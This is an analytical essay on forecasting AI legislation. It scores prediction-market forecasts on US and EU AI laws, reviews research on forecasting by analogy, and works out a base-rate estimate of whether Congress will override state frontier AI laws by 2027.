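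Kalshi's contract on whether a federal AI law would be enacted by the end of 2025 began trading in May 2024. It stood at 6% when Quiver Quantitative, a market-data site, described it, and had fallen to one cent (about 1%) by December 2025. Robinhood's page for the contract, *AI regulation becomes federal law in 2025*, explains that the Take It Down Act did not trigger a payout because it covers publishing fake images, not creating, training, using or exporting language models.

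Polymarket's contract on whether the US would enact an AI safety bill in 2025 listed the provisions that would count, such as limits on how companies train AI or a ban on using it for certain applications. It resolved "no" after about $129,000 of trading, according to Orrery's *U.S. enacts AI safety bill in 2025?*. Near the end, a "yes" contract cost a tenth of a cent, according to Struct's *US enacts AI safety bill in 2025*. The outcome was still arguable, because the defence act that Congress passed that December required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems, which on a literal reading prevents the use of some AI systems.

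### Prices for 2026

Traders were less confident that Congress would do nothing in 2026. Kalshi's new contract put the chance of a law at 32% in March, according to Solflare's *Will AI regulation become law in 2026?*, and at 26% in June, according to Octagon AI. The contract covers laws that restrict products built on large language models, including limits on Americans' use of foreign ones, so a ban on Chinese chatbots might count even if it were unrelated to safety. But even at the rate Congress has passed narrow internet laws, the chance of a law in half a year is only about 10%, so the June price looks high.

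A similar contract on Polymarket fell from 30 cents on 18 May (Orrery, *U.S. enacts AI safety bill before 2027?*) to 9 cents on 3 June (ClearMarket, *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety bill before 2027?*). Nothing obvious in Congress explains the fall, and the first detailed bipartisan draft came out on 4 June. In May the market had only about $1,900 of liquidity, so one modest trade could have moved the price a lot. A price from a market that small is not much better evidence than the opinions of a few interested people.

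Metaculus' *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute or executive order* had 820 forecasters and stood at 21% in July 2026. Manifold's *Will the U.S. enact an AI safety federal statute*, a copy of the question on a play-money market, gives the criteria. Any new requirement on a private AI company, such as incident reporting, counts if its purpose is to prevent material harm from AI's general capabilities or misuse. In October, President Trump's task force told companies to report incidents. If an executive order made that instruction binding, the Metaculus question could resolve "yes" without action by Congress, and the 21% forecast would have a Brier score of 0.62 instead of 0.04.

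| Event | Forecast | Brier score if it does not happen |
|---|---|---|
| Kalshi: law restricting language-model products by the end of 2026 | 32% in March, 26% in June | 0.10, 0.07 |
| Polymarket: AI safety law by the end of 2026 | 30% in May, 9% in June | 0.09, 0.01 |
| Metaculus: AI safety law or executive order in 2026 | 21% in July | 0.04 |
| Manifold: federal override of state AI laws by 3 January 2027 | 24% in March | 0.06 |

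Under Manifold's terms, a federal law overriding only some kinds of state AI law would be enough for a yes on the last question in the table. Congress had passed no such law by 6 December.

In February 2026, traders in Manifold's market *What AI regulations will the US Congress pass into law* gave Congress a 71% chance of restricting deepfakes of real people by January 2027 and a 26% chance of restricting models above a certain size. The market had only 18 traders, but its ranking matches Congress's record on intimate images and frontier AI.

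Predictions with two parts are easy to overrate. In October 2025 the State of AI Report, an annual industry review, predicted that Trump would issue an order banning state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump signed an order two months later, but it relies on lawsuits and does not ban any state laws. The report's publishers counted this as half the prediction in *Who Gets to Regulate AI in America?* and acknowledged that courts are slow. Someone who thought the order had an 80% chance, and that the Supreme Court would then have a 10% chance of ruling against it within a year, should have given the whole prediction an 8% chance.

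### The EU's AI Act

Questions about the EU were more informative, because by 2023 the AI Act was likely to pass but its timing and form were uncertain. In June 2023, 33 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the EU Parliament endorse a negotiating mandate for the AI Act* (2023) gave a 62% chance that Parliament would adopt its position before 16 June. Parliament adopted it on 14 June.

That autumn, Metaculus users opened a question on the Act's most disputed chapter, *Will the EU AI Act implement regulations on foundation models?* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023). France, Germany and Italy came out against strict rules a month later, so the outcome was uncertain. The crowd forecast was 95% when Improve the News' *EU Agrees on Landmark AI Regulation Deal* reported the December agreement, but by then the negotiators had settled most of the matter.

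The main question on timing was *When will the EU pass the AI Act?*, which PhilippSchoenegger (2021) opened on Metaculus. The crowd's last estimate was 30 May 2024, nine days after the Council gave its final approval. That estimate was easier to make because Parliament had approved the final text in March and only the Council's vote remained.

Good Judgment Open's *Will the adopted EU Artificial Intelligence (AI) Act be published* (2023) asked whether the EU would publish the adopted Act in its official journal before 25 May 2024. Its 40 forecasters gave a final probability of 16%, and the EU published the Act in July. The Council approved the Act only four days before the deadline, so 16% was probably too high, perhaps because some forecasters had not updated their earlier answers.

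None of these sites seems to have carried a question on whether the EU would postpone the high-risk duties, although this became one of the most important events in the Act's history. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the nearest equivalent, a mid-2024 survey of 29 European experts. They agreed that the success of AI regulation over time would depend more on implementation and enforcement than on its scope or technical details. This was a useful clue, since late standards and slow national authorities caused the delay. But the experts rated the likelihood of policies on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and at least some of the statements had no date, so nobody can calculate a Brier score from their answers.

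### Easy questions and skill

The table scores the main forecasts on questions that have been settled.

| Platform | Question | Forecast | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative | Federal AI statute before 2026 | 4% in May 2025, 1% at the close | No | 0.0016, 0.0001 |
| Metaculus | Federal AI bill before 2026 | 65% in January 2025, 5% in September | No, if the Take It Down Act does not count | 0.42, 0.0025 |
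| Kalshi | Federal AI law before 2026 | 1% in December 2025 | No | 0.0001 |
| Metaculus | Parliament's position before 16 June 2023 | 62% in June 2023 | Yes | 0.14 |
| Metaculus | Foundation-model rules in the AI Act | 95% in December 2023 | Yes | 0.0025 |
| Good Judgment Open | AI Act published before 25 May 2024 | 16% at the close | No | 0.03 |

Someone who answered 0% to every American question in the table would have had a perfect score without knowing anything about AI. These questions therefore can't show whether the crowds had any skill beyond knowing that Congress rarely passes laws on technology. The January 2025 forecast shows that some forecasters either didn't know this or misread the question.

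It is also hard to tell which of two low forecasts is more accurate. Suppose the true chance of a federal AI statute in any eight months is 2%, and one forecaster always says 2% while another always says 4%. The better forecaster's Brier score would be lower by only 0.0004 on average, and it would take roughly 800 independent questions to distinguish that difference clearly from luck. Longer horizons would help because the probabilities would be further from zero, but the results would take years to arrive.

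Metaculus staff reviewed 64 settled yes-or-no questions about AI, including some on legislation. The crowd's average Brier score was 0.207, and a version weighted toward forecasters with good records scored 0.182. Both are better than the 0.25 that results from always answering 50%. The staff argued that the questions were hard, and calculated that even a perfectly calibrated crowd would have done worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. This is a fair defence of AI forecasts in general, but answering 50% is too weak a standard for legislation, where the obvious alternative is to assume that the bill will fail.

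### Forecasts based on analogy

Few people who predicted AI law from history gave both a date and a probability. The economist Samuel Hammond came close in the Foundation for American Innovation's *Will There Be Major AI Legislation Before 2025?* (2023). He bet that Congress would pass "major AI regulation" by 10 January 2025, risking $800 to win $400, which makes sense only for someone who thinks the chance is at least two in three.

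Hammond used the Covid-19 pandemic as his analogue. Congress passed a $2.2 trillion relief law about two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and he expected a similar moment of alarm about AI within 12 to 18 months. He knew the objections, including the base rate for Congress, but argued that base rates are misleading because political change comes in sudden bursts. Even the base rate for narrow internet laws implies only about a 27% chance of one passing during the 17 months of the bet. Congress passed no general AI statute in that time, and the Take It Down Act came four months after the deadline. Unless some other law met the terms, Hammond's implied probability scores 0.44 or worse. The pandemic was a poor analogue because it had already shut down much of the economy when Congress acted, and AI had caused no comparable emergency.

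He also cited a 75% forecast on Metaculus that laws requiring human-like AI systems to identify themselves would be in place before 2025. The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its disclosure duty for chatbots was not due to apply until August 2026. The forecast scores 0.06 if "in place" means enacted and 0.56 if it means that companies had to comply.

In notes written in June 2013 and later posted online, an independent essayist tried to estimate how long governments take to respond to new technology. The essayist distinguished regulatory *delay*, the wait for permission to use something new, from regulatory *lag*, the wait for rules on something already in use. People were manipulating telephone networks by the 1960s, but Congress did not pass its main law on computer hacking until the mid-1980s. High-speed computer trading became possible in 1998 and caused a public controversy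 after a sudden market crash in 2010, but there was still no American statute governing it in 2013. The essayist concluded that the response to a new technology usually takes about as long as a political cycle, so AI might advance for five years or more without meaningful political control.

The notes included one fairly specific forecast, that there would be no significant regulation of high-speed trading for years. This was right about Congress but less so about Europe, where the EU adopted rules in 2014 and applied them, including in London, from January 2018. The general conclusion that regulation takes years also held for drones and self-driving cars. The FAA issued its main drone rule three years after the notes and its tracking rule after seven and a half. The federal order to report self-driving crashes came after eight years, and Congress still has not passed a general law on the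 cars. But "years" fits almost any outcome, and the notes also record an exception: American regulators issued new trading limits about a month after the 2010 crash. A reader of the notes suggested aviation's lag of about 20 years as a typical figure, but correctly doubted that drones would take so long.

In August 2022 Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, argued that parts of the EU's AI rules would probably spread abroad. They built on earlier accounts of how EU standards had influenced other countries. Other governments might copy the law, and companies might follow it everywhere because one version of a product is cheaper than two. They thought large American companies with high-risk systems were especially likely to do so.

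Nobody can test Siegmann and Anderljung's prediction about companies until the EU's high-risk duties apply in December 2027. The evidence on whether other governments copy the EU's law is mixed. Colorado's 2024 law resembled the EU's high-risk rules, and South Korea's has a similar category of "high-impact" AI, but Colorado has since replaced its law with a narrower one. Siegmann and Anderljung did not expect every part of the EU's law to spread, so a few examples can't prove them right or wrong. A forecast with a number, such as the share of the ten largest economies with binding duties on high-risk AI by 2027, would have been more useful.

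The boldest general claim came from Kreps, who wrote in May 2024 that Congress rarely writes new law for a new technology. She allowed an exception when nothing in existing law fits, as with nuclear weapons. Her claim has held up well as a short-term forecast for AI. In August 2026, the Take It Down Act was still the only enacted law that Steptoe listed. But Congress eventually legislated on most of the older technologies, even drones, which existing aviation law already covered. Crypto, one of her own examples, got a federal statute 14 months after she wrote.

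Her explanation, that members of Congress gain few votes by legislating on technology, has held up less well. The near-unanimous votes on intimate images and children's safety suggest that members see something to gain on some subjects. Her list of those who regulate technology when Congress does not included federal agencies, journalists, investors and developers, but left out state legislatures. Colorado's governor had signed the first broad state AI law nine days before her article appeared, and California and New York both enacted frontier AI laws within 19 months of its publication.

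## How to choose analogues for advanced AI

Samuel Hammond's failed bet on a federal AI law relied on one analogue, the pandemic, which he had picked himself. Researchers have tested whether people forecast better when they choose analogues by a fixed method. None of the experiments below involved legislation, but they offer some guidance on how to choose analogues for AI law and how much to trust them.

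### Experiments on analogies

Green and Armstrong (2007), in *Structured analogies for forecasting*, asked experts to predict the decisions people made in eight real conflicts. Some experts gave only their judgement. Others listed as many similar past cases as they could, rated how similar each was, and matched its outcome to a possible outcome of the conflict they were forecasting. An administrator then turned the ratings into a forecast, so experts could not drop an inconvenient case at the end.

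The unaided experts were right 32% of the time, little better than chance. The structured forecasts were right 46% of the time, which is still less than half. Accuracy rose to 60% for experts who could think of at least two analogues and had direct experience of the closest one. Those experts may have known more, so we can't attribute the 60% entirely to the method.

The experiment closest to lawmaking is reported in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events* (Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues, 2014). The government of an EU country planned to give students up to €400 towards a laptop and to train parents in internet safety. The researchers asked 55 experts five questions about take-up, such as what share of students would buy a laptop, and compared their answers with what happened.

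| Method | Experts | Improvement over unaided judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Recall analogues, then forecast alone | 20 | 8.4% |
| Forecast anonymously, see the group's average and extremes, then revise | 10 | 27% |
| Recall analogues alone, then discuss them and agree on a forecast | 5 | 54.4% |

The last row describes a single group that met for three hours in a restaurant. All five members ranked high on expertise, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from the discussion. Green and Armstrong had found that collaboration did not help. The 8.4% result is also a weak test of analogies, because each expert recalled only about one per scheme. Those who recalled two or three seemed to do better.

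Lovallo, Clarke and Camerer (2012), in *Robust analogizing and the outside view*, studied business forecasts, where past cases are plentiful. For private-equity investments, a full reference class worked better than a few analogues familiar to the decision maker. For film revenues, weighting each past case by its similarity to the new one gave better predictions than regression models did. Lovallo explains in McKinsey's *How to take the ‘outside view’* that people rated how similar a new film was to each of 40 others after seeing little more than a poster and a line or two of description.

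These results only partly apply to legislation. A film has 40 comparable films with known revenues, whereas a forecaster of AI law has perhaps ten comparable laws, some of them unfinished. Take-up of a laptop subsidy depends on what the public does after a government has acted, while a forecaster of AI law has to predict whether the government will act. The practices that seem most likely to carry over are using several cases instead of one, rating similarity before making a forecast, and consulting people who worked on the earlier cases. For a federal override of state AI laws, those people would be congressional staff who worked on spam or food labelling.

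A forecaster who follows the steps can still go wrong by choosing the cases badly. *The Global Warming Alarm* (Green 2011) collected 71 suggested analogues to concern about climate change and kept 26. By Green's coding, none of these alarms had proved accurate, governments had acted on 23, and 20 of those actions had done harm. He predicted that action on climate change would do harm too.

The statistician Andrew Gelman had worked on one of the 26 cases, radon gas in homes. Gelman (2013), in *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles*, liked the method but disputed the coding. Green had marked the radon forecasts as wrong in direction, although radon is generally thought to cause several thousand extra cancers a year in the United States. Green had also coded the policy as harmful, but Gelman thought most observers would say it saved lives at a reasonable cost.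 One of Gelman's readers pointed out that the list looked biased because it included no accurate alarms.

### Matching on what produces the law

Holyoak (2004), in *Analogy*, defines two situations as analogous if their elements stand in the same relationships, even when the elements differ. Darwin could compare farm breeding with natural selection because both determine which animals reproduce, although only one involves a farmer. In law, the elements are the features of the technology, such as whether it is software or how fast it spreads. The relationships are among the people who write a rule, those who want it, those who pay for it and those who enforce it.

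A forecaster should therefore choose cases that match the AI case on four points: which legislature has to act and by what procedure, what type of instrument it is using, who wants the law and who would be burdened by it, and whether a regulator already has power over the activity. This follows from Narayanan and Kapoor's point in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a reference class is only as good as the similarity between the processes that generate the events.

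Choosing analogues by appearance can be misleading. Electric and self-driving cars are often the same vehicles, but the regulatory history of electric cars is about a regulator's sales deadlines, and the history of self-driving cars is about whether states or Congress should make the rules. Drones and stablecoins look nothing alike, yet both industries asked for federal rules because they could not safely do business without them.

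Each extra matching question removes cases, and a forecaster who already knows the outcomes can choose the questions that produce the answer they want. Two classes based on the type of instrument illustrate the approach.

#### Bills in Congress

The broadest class for any federal AI bill is all bills in Congress.

| Congress | Introduced | Became law | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | 8,911 | 282 | 3.2% |
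| 2015–16 | 10,078 | 329 | 3.3% |
| 2021–22 | 15,231 | 365 | 2.4% |
| 2025–26, unfinished | 15,983 | 149 | 0.9% |

The first two rows come from the data company Quorum (2016) and count bills sent to the president. The third comes from Heidenreich's *US 117th Congress Data Exploration*, which also found that only 7% of bills got a vote and that 36% of those became law. For the current Congress, the introductions come from the Congressional Record's *Interim Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026) and its *Résumé of Congressional Activity* (2026), which runs to 31 August. The laws are counted to 23 November and come from the National Archives' *Public Laws* (2026) and its list for the first session, *119th Congress* (2026).

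The 2% to 3% figure can mislead in both directions. Many successful bills are minor, such as one in 2026 that lifted restrictions on a parcel of land in Paducah, Kentucky, so a major AI bill should have worse odds than average. But the figure also misses ideas that pass inside another bill. The food-labelling bills of 2015 and 2016 would mostly count as failures, although Congress enacted a labelling law under the number of a marine research bill.

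The rate also applies to a single bill rather than a whole subject, and Bullis counted dozens of AI bills. If there were 40, each with an independent 2.4% chance of passing, the chance that at least one would pass would be 62%. The true chance is far lower, because rival bills on one subject face the same objections and the same Senate, so they mostly succeed or fail together.

For a question with a deadline, it is more useful to know how often a bill that has passed one chamber also passes the other. In 2025 the House passed 375 of its own bills and the Senate passed 109 of its own. By the end of the year, the other chamber had passed only 52 of these 484 bills, or 11%. Bills tend to become law late in a Congress. The president signed 47 of the 149 laws, almost a third, between 2 September and 23 November 2026.

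#### European product laws

The AI Act's high-risk duties belong to a different class, EU laws on product safety and standards. Most of these laws set a date from which companies must comply, and companies usually need technical standards or an approved testing body before they can.

| EU rules, with year adopted | Original start | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Toys (2009) | July 2011 | Started on time |
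| Cosmetics (2009) | July 2013 | Started on time |
| Construction products (2011) | July 2013 | Started on time |
| Protective equipment (2016) | April 2018 | Started on time |
| Gas appliances (2016) | April 2018 | Started on time |
| Medical devices (2017) | May 2020 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Diagnostic tests (2017) | May 2022 | Started, but most existing tests got three to five more years |
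| Drones (2019) | January 2023 | Postponed by 12 months |
| Cybersecurity of wireless devices (2021) | August 2024 | Postponed by 12 months |
| General product safety (2023) | December 2024 | Started on time |
| Battery makers' supply-chain checks (2023) | August 2025 | Postponed by 24 months |

The EU postponed duties in five of the eleven cases (45%). All five depended on new standards, or on testing or verification bodies that were in short supply. The EU attributed the April 2020 medical device delay to the pandemic, but too few bodies had been approved to certify devices under the new rules, and that shortage led to a further extension in 2023. The six laws that started on time mostly updated systems that companies already knew. The list isn't complete, and delayed laws are easier to notice than punctual ones, so the rate of delay across EU product law as a whole is probably lower than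 45%.

Of the eight cases the EU had settled by the end of 2022, it had postponed three, which gives a base rate of 38% for postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties. A forecaster who looked only at laws that depended on missing standards or testers would have found three postponements in three cases, and Laplace's rule of succession would have given (3 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 80%. The usual delay was 12 months, close to the 12 and 16 months by which the EU postponed the AI Act's duties.

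The same class suggests that the EU may postpone the AI Act again. Of the five postponed laws, two were postponed a second time, the one on medical devices in 2023 and the one on diagnostic tests in 2024. Both faced a shortage of certifiers, and counting them as one case gives one repeat delay in four cases, which the rule of succession converts to a 33% chance. A one-in-three chance that the EU moves the December 2027 date seems reasonable while most of the standards are unfinished.

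The fact that a deadline hasn't been postponed yet is weak evidence that it will hold. The EU formally postponed the medical device rules and the battery checks about a month before they were due to apply, and the AI Act's duties six days before.

### The case against analogues

Hatz collects objections to the nuclear comparison. Critics point out that AI is a general-purpose technology, is digital and hard to detect, comes largely from companies instead of governments, and develops quickly and unpredictably. Most of these objections apply to comparisons with any older technology. Speed and generality matter most for forecasting law.

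AI changes so fast that the models Congress debates at the start of a two-year term are obsolete by the end. A history in which lawmakers had ten years to argue about the same device may not apply. AI also has many uses. A law on drones concerns one agency and a few industries, but a law on AI can affect medicine, defence, copyright and schools, so it draws in more committees and more opponents. Histories of narrow technologies may therefore make a general AI statute look too likely. AI could also change politics itself by putting many people out of work, persuading voters or helping to write the bills. Spam and food labels did not do this, although social media did change how politicians campaigned while Congress was deciding what to do about it.

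The main reply to critics of analogues is that forecasting without them has no better record. *Timid choices and bold forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) links overoptimistic forecasts to the habit of treating each problem as unique. Forecasts of legislation based only on the details of the case at hand have often failed in this way, from the genetic engineering bills of 1977 to Hammond's bet. Forecasters who reason about advanced AI without reference classes also disagree widely. In a 2022 tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting expert put it at 0.38%. Few participants changed their minds after months of argument, even though there were prizes for persuading others.

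This reply defends analogues only relative to the other method, and both could be poor. The objections are also much stronger for long-term forecasts than for short-term ones. AI advanced rapidly from 2022 to 2026, and Congress still behaved much as it had on privacy. Over the next year or so, the number of votes a bill needs in the Senate will matter more than the speed of AI. Over ten years, the objections are hard to answer, and a forecaster should give the histories much less weight.

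### A procedure

A forecaster can guard against most of the mistakes described so far by working in a fixed order:

1. Define the outcome and the deadline so precisely that a stranger could settle the question.
2. List the analogues before checking how they turned out, and ask someone who disagrees to add more.
3. Weight each class by how well it matches on the four questions about legislature, instrument, support and regulator.
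4. Combine the classes' base rates into a weighted average.
5. Adjust the average, modestly, for what is particular to the new case.
6. Record the forecast, the date, the weights and the reasons.
7. Score the forecast, and each class separately, when the deadline passes.

Some evidence supports the advice to adjust modestly. Green and Armstrong also co-wrote *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (2016), a review that urges forecasters to be conservative by staying close to what is already known. It found 105 papers with experimental comparisons, of which 102 supported its guidelines, and ignoring a single guideline raised errors by more than two-fifths on average. Such nearly unanimous support deserves some suspicion, because Green and Armstrong were partly judging their own methods.

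### Will Congress override state frontier AI laws by the end of 2027?

The usual question is whether a federal law displacing these state laws will be signed by 31 December 2027. "Signed" would exclude a law passed over a veto, so "becomes law" is better. A precise version is whether, between 6 December 2026 and 31 December 2027, an act of Congress will become law that stops California or New York from enforcing any duty in their frontier AI laws. A temporary suspension counts, but executive orders and court rulings don't.

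*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported in September that lawmakers were more willing to regulate but might not act quickly. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that Senate negotiators wanted to combine an override with a duty of care for AI companies and a federal power to block unsafe models. The earlier 269-page House draft would have required audits of leading developers twice a year, according to *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (Tech Times, 2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

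#### Three base rates

Congress has passed no general law on privacy or platforms in the 31 years from 1996 to 2026. The rule of succession gives a 1 in 33 chance (about 3%) that it will pass one in the next year.

Of the ten attempts to override state law examined earlier, which covered any subject, four succeeded. Because this question has a deadline, the forecast should use the rate of success per year rather than the 40% of attempts that succeeded. Counting from the first bills, supporters spent roughly 11 years in total on the four successes and about 39 on the six failures, mostly those on data breaches and self-driving cars. Four laws in 50 years is 0.08 a year, or about an 8% chance over the 13 months in question. Leaving out data breaches, on which Congress was often inactive, raises the chance to 14%.

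Supporters of overriding state AI laws have tried four times since 2025, in a budget bill, a defence bill and the two drafts of 2026. None has become law. The rule of succession gives the next attempt about a 17% chance of becoming law. This forecast assumes one more serious attempt by the deadline.

These classes don't fully satisfy the second step, because anyone who follows AI policy already knows how the ten attempts ended and so couldn't list them blind.

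#### Weights

Each class gets one point for each of the four questions on which it matches. General technology statutes match on the legislature and the lack of a dedicated regulator, so they get 2 points. Overrides on any subject match on the legislature, the instrument and usually the industry's support, so they get 3. Overrides of state AI laws match on all four questions, which would give them 4 points. But largely the same people made all four attempts within 17 months, so the attempts amount to little more than one case, and halving the score for this reason gives 2.

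The weighted average is (2 × 3% + 3 × 8% + 2 × 17%) ÷ 7, or about 9%. The table shows how the average changes when a forecaster chooses differently.

| Choice | Weights (general, any override, AI override) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 2, 3, 2 | 9% |
| Equal weights | 1, 1, 1 | 9% |
| No halving for the AI attempts | 2, 3, 4 | 11% |
| Mostly Congress's general record | 6, 3, 1 | 6% |
| Mostly the AI attempts | 1, 2, 7 | 14% |
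| As above, but using 40% for overrides on any subject | 2, 3, 2 | 23% |

Whatever the weights, the answer stays between the lowest base rate, 3%, and the highest, 17%. Ignoring the deadline changes the answer more than any reasonable change in the weights. Two people who disagree about this question should therefore compare how they counted before arguing over which history is more like AI.

#### Adjustments

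The next step is easiest in odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 9% equals odds of about 0.10.

| Particular of this case | Multiply the odds by |
|---|---|
| Both chambers have drafted an override, and two annual defence bills could become law before the deadline | 1.5 |
| The subject is broad, and complying with the state laws is cheap, unlike in most past successes | 0.7 |
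| Three of the four successful overrides became law in the second year of a Congress, and 2027 is a first year | 0.7 |
| A Democratic Congress faces a Republican president | 1 |

The multipliers are judgements, and another forecaster might choose others. Divided government alone is no reason to lower the odds in the last row, because presidents signed three of the four overrides, in 1996, 1998 and 2016, when the other party controlled Congress. The defence bills matter because the ordinary route is so slow. Even if one chamber were certain to pass a separate override bill in 2027, judging by the 2025 record, the other would have only an 11% chance of passing it by the end of the year.

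Multiplying gives odds of about 0.07, or a probability of 7%. The case against analogues calls for one more adjustment. If there is a 10% chance that AI changes politics so much by the end of 2027 that none of these histories applies, and an override would then have a 25% chance, the forecast becomes 0.9 × 7% + 0.1 × 25%, or about 9%. The adjustments have roughly cancelled out. Even a strong version of the objection, with a 50% chance that the histories no longer apply, raises the forecast by only seven points, to 16%. The objection would matter far more for a deadline in 2035.

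In March, Manifold traders had put the probability at 24% on a similar question with an earlier deadline. The gap might reflect information that the base rates don't capture, or the traders might have underestimated how slowly Congress works.

#### Recording and scoring

The record should include each class's forecast, because a single question provides little evidence about which class deserves more weight. It should also list the events that would change the overall forecast. For example, an override clause in the final text of a defence bill would justify a large increase, but another hearing would not.

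| Forecast | Brier score if no override becomes law | Brier score if one does |
|---|---|---|
| General technology statutes, 3% | 0.001 | 0.94 |
| Overrides on any subject, 8% | 0.006 | 0.85 |
| Overrides of state AI laws, 17% | 0.029 | 0.69 |
| Final forecast, 9% | 0.008 | 0.83 |

If no override passes, the class that gave the lowest probability will score best, but that one result would be a poor reason to rely on it. A forecaster can learn which classes to trust only by scoring them on many questions, including some where the law has a real chance of passing, such as whether the EU will postpone a deadline or a state will copy California.
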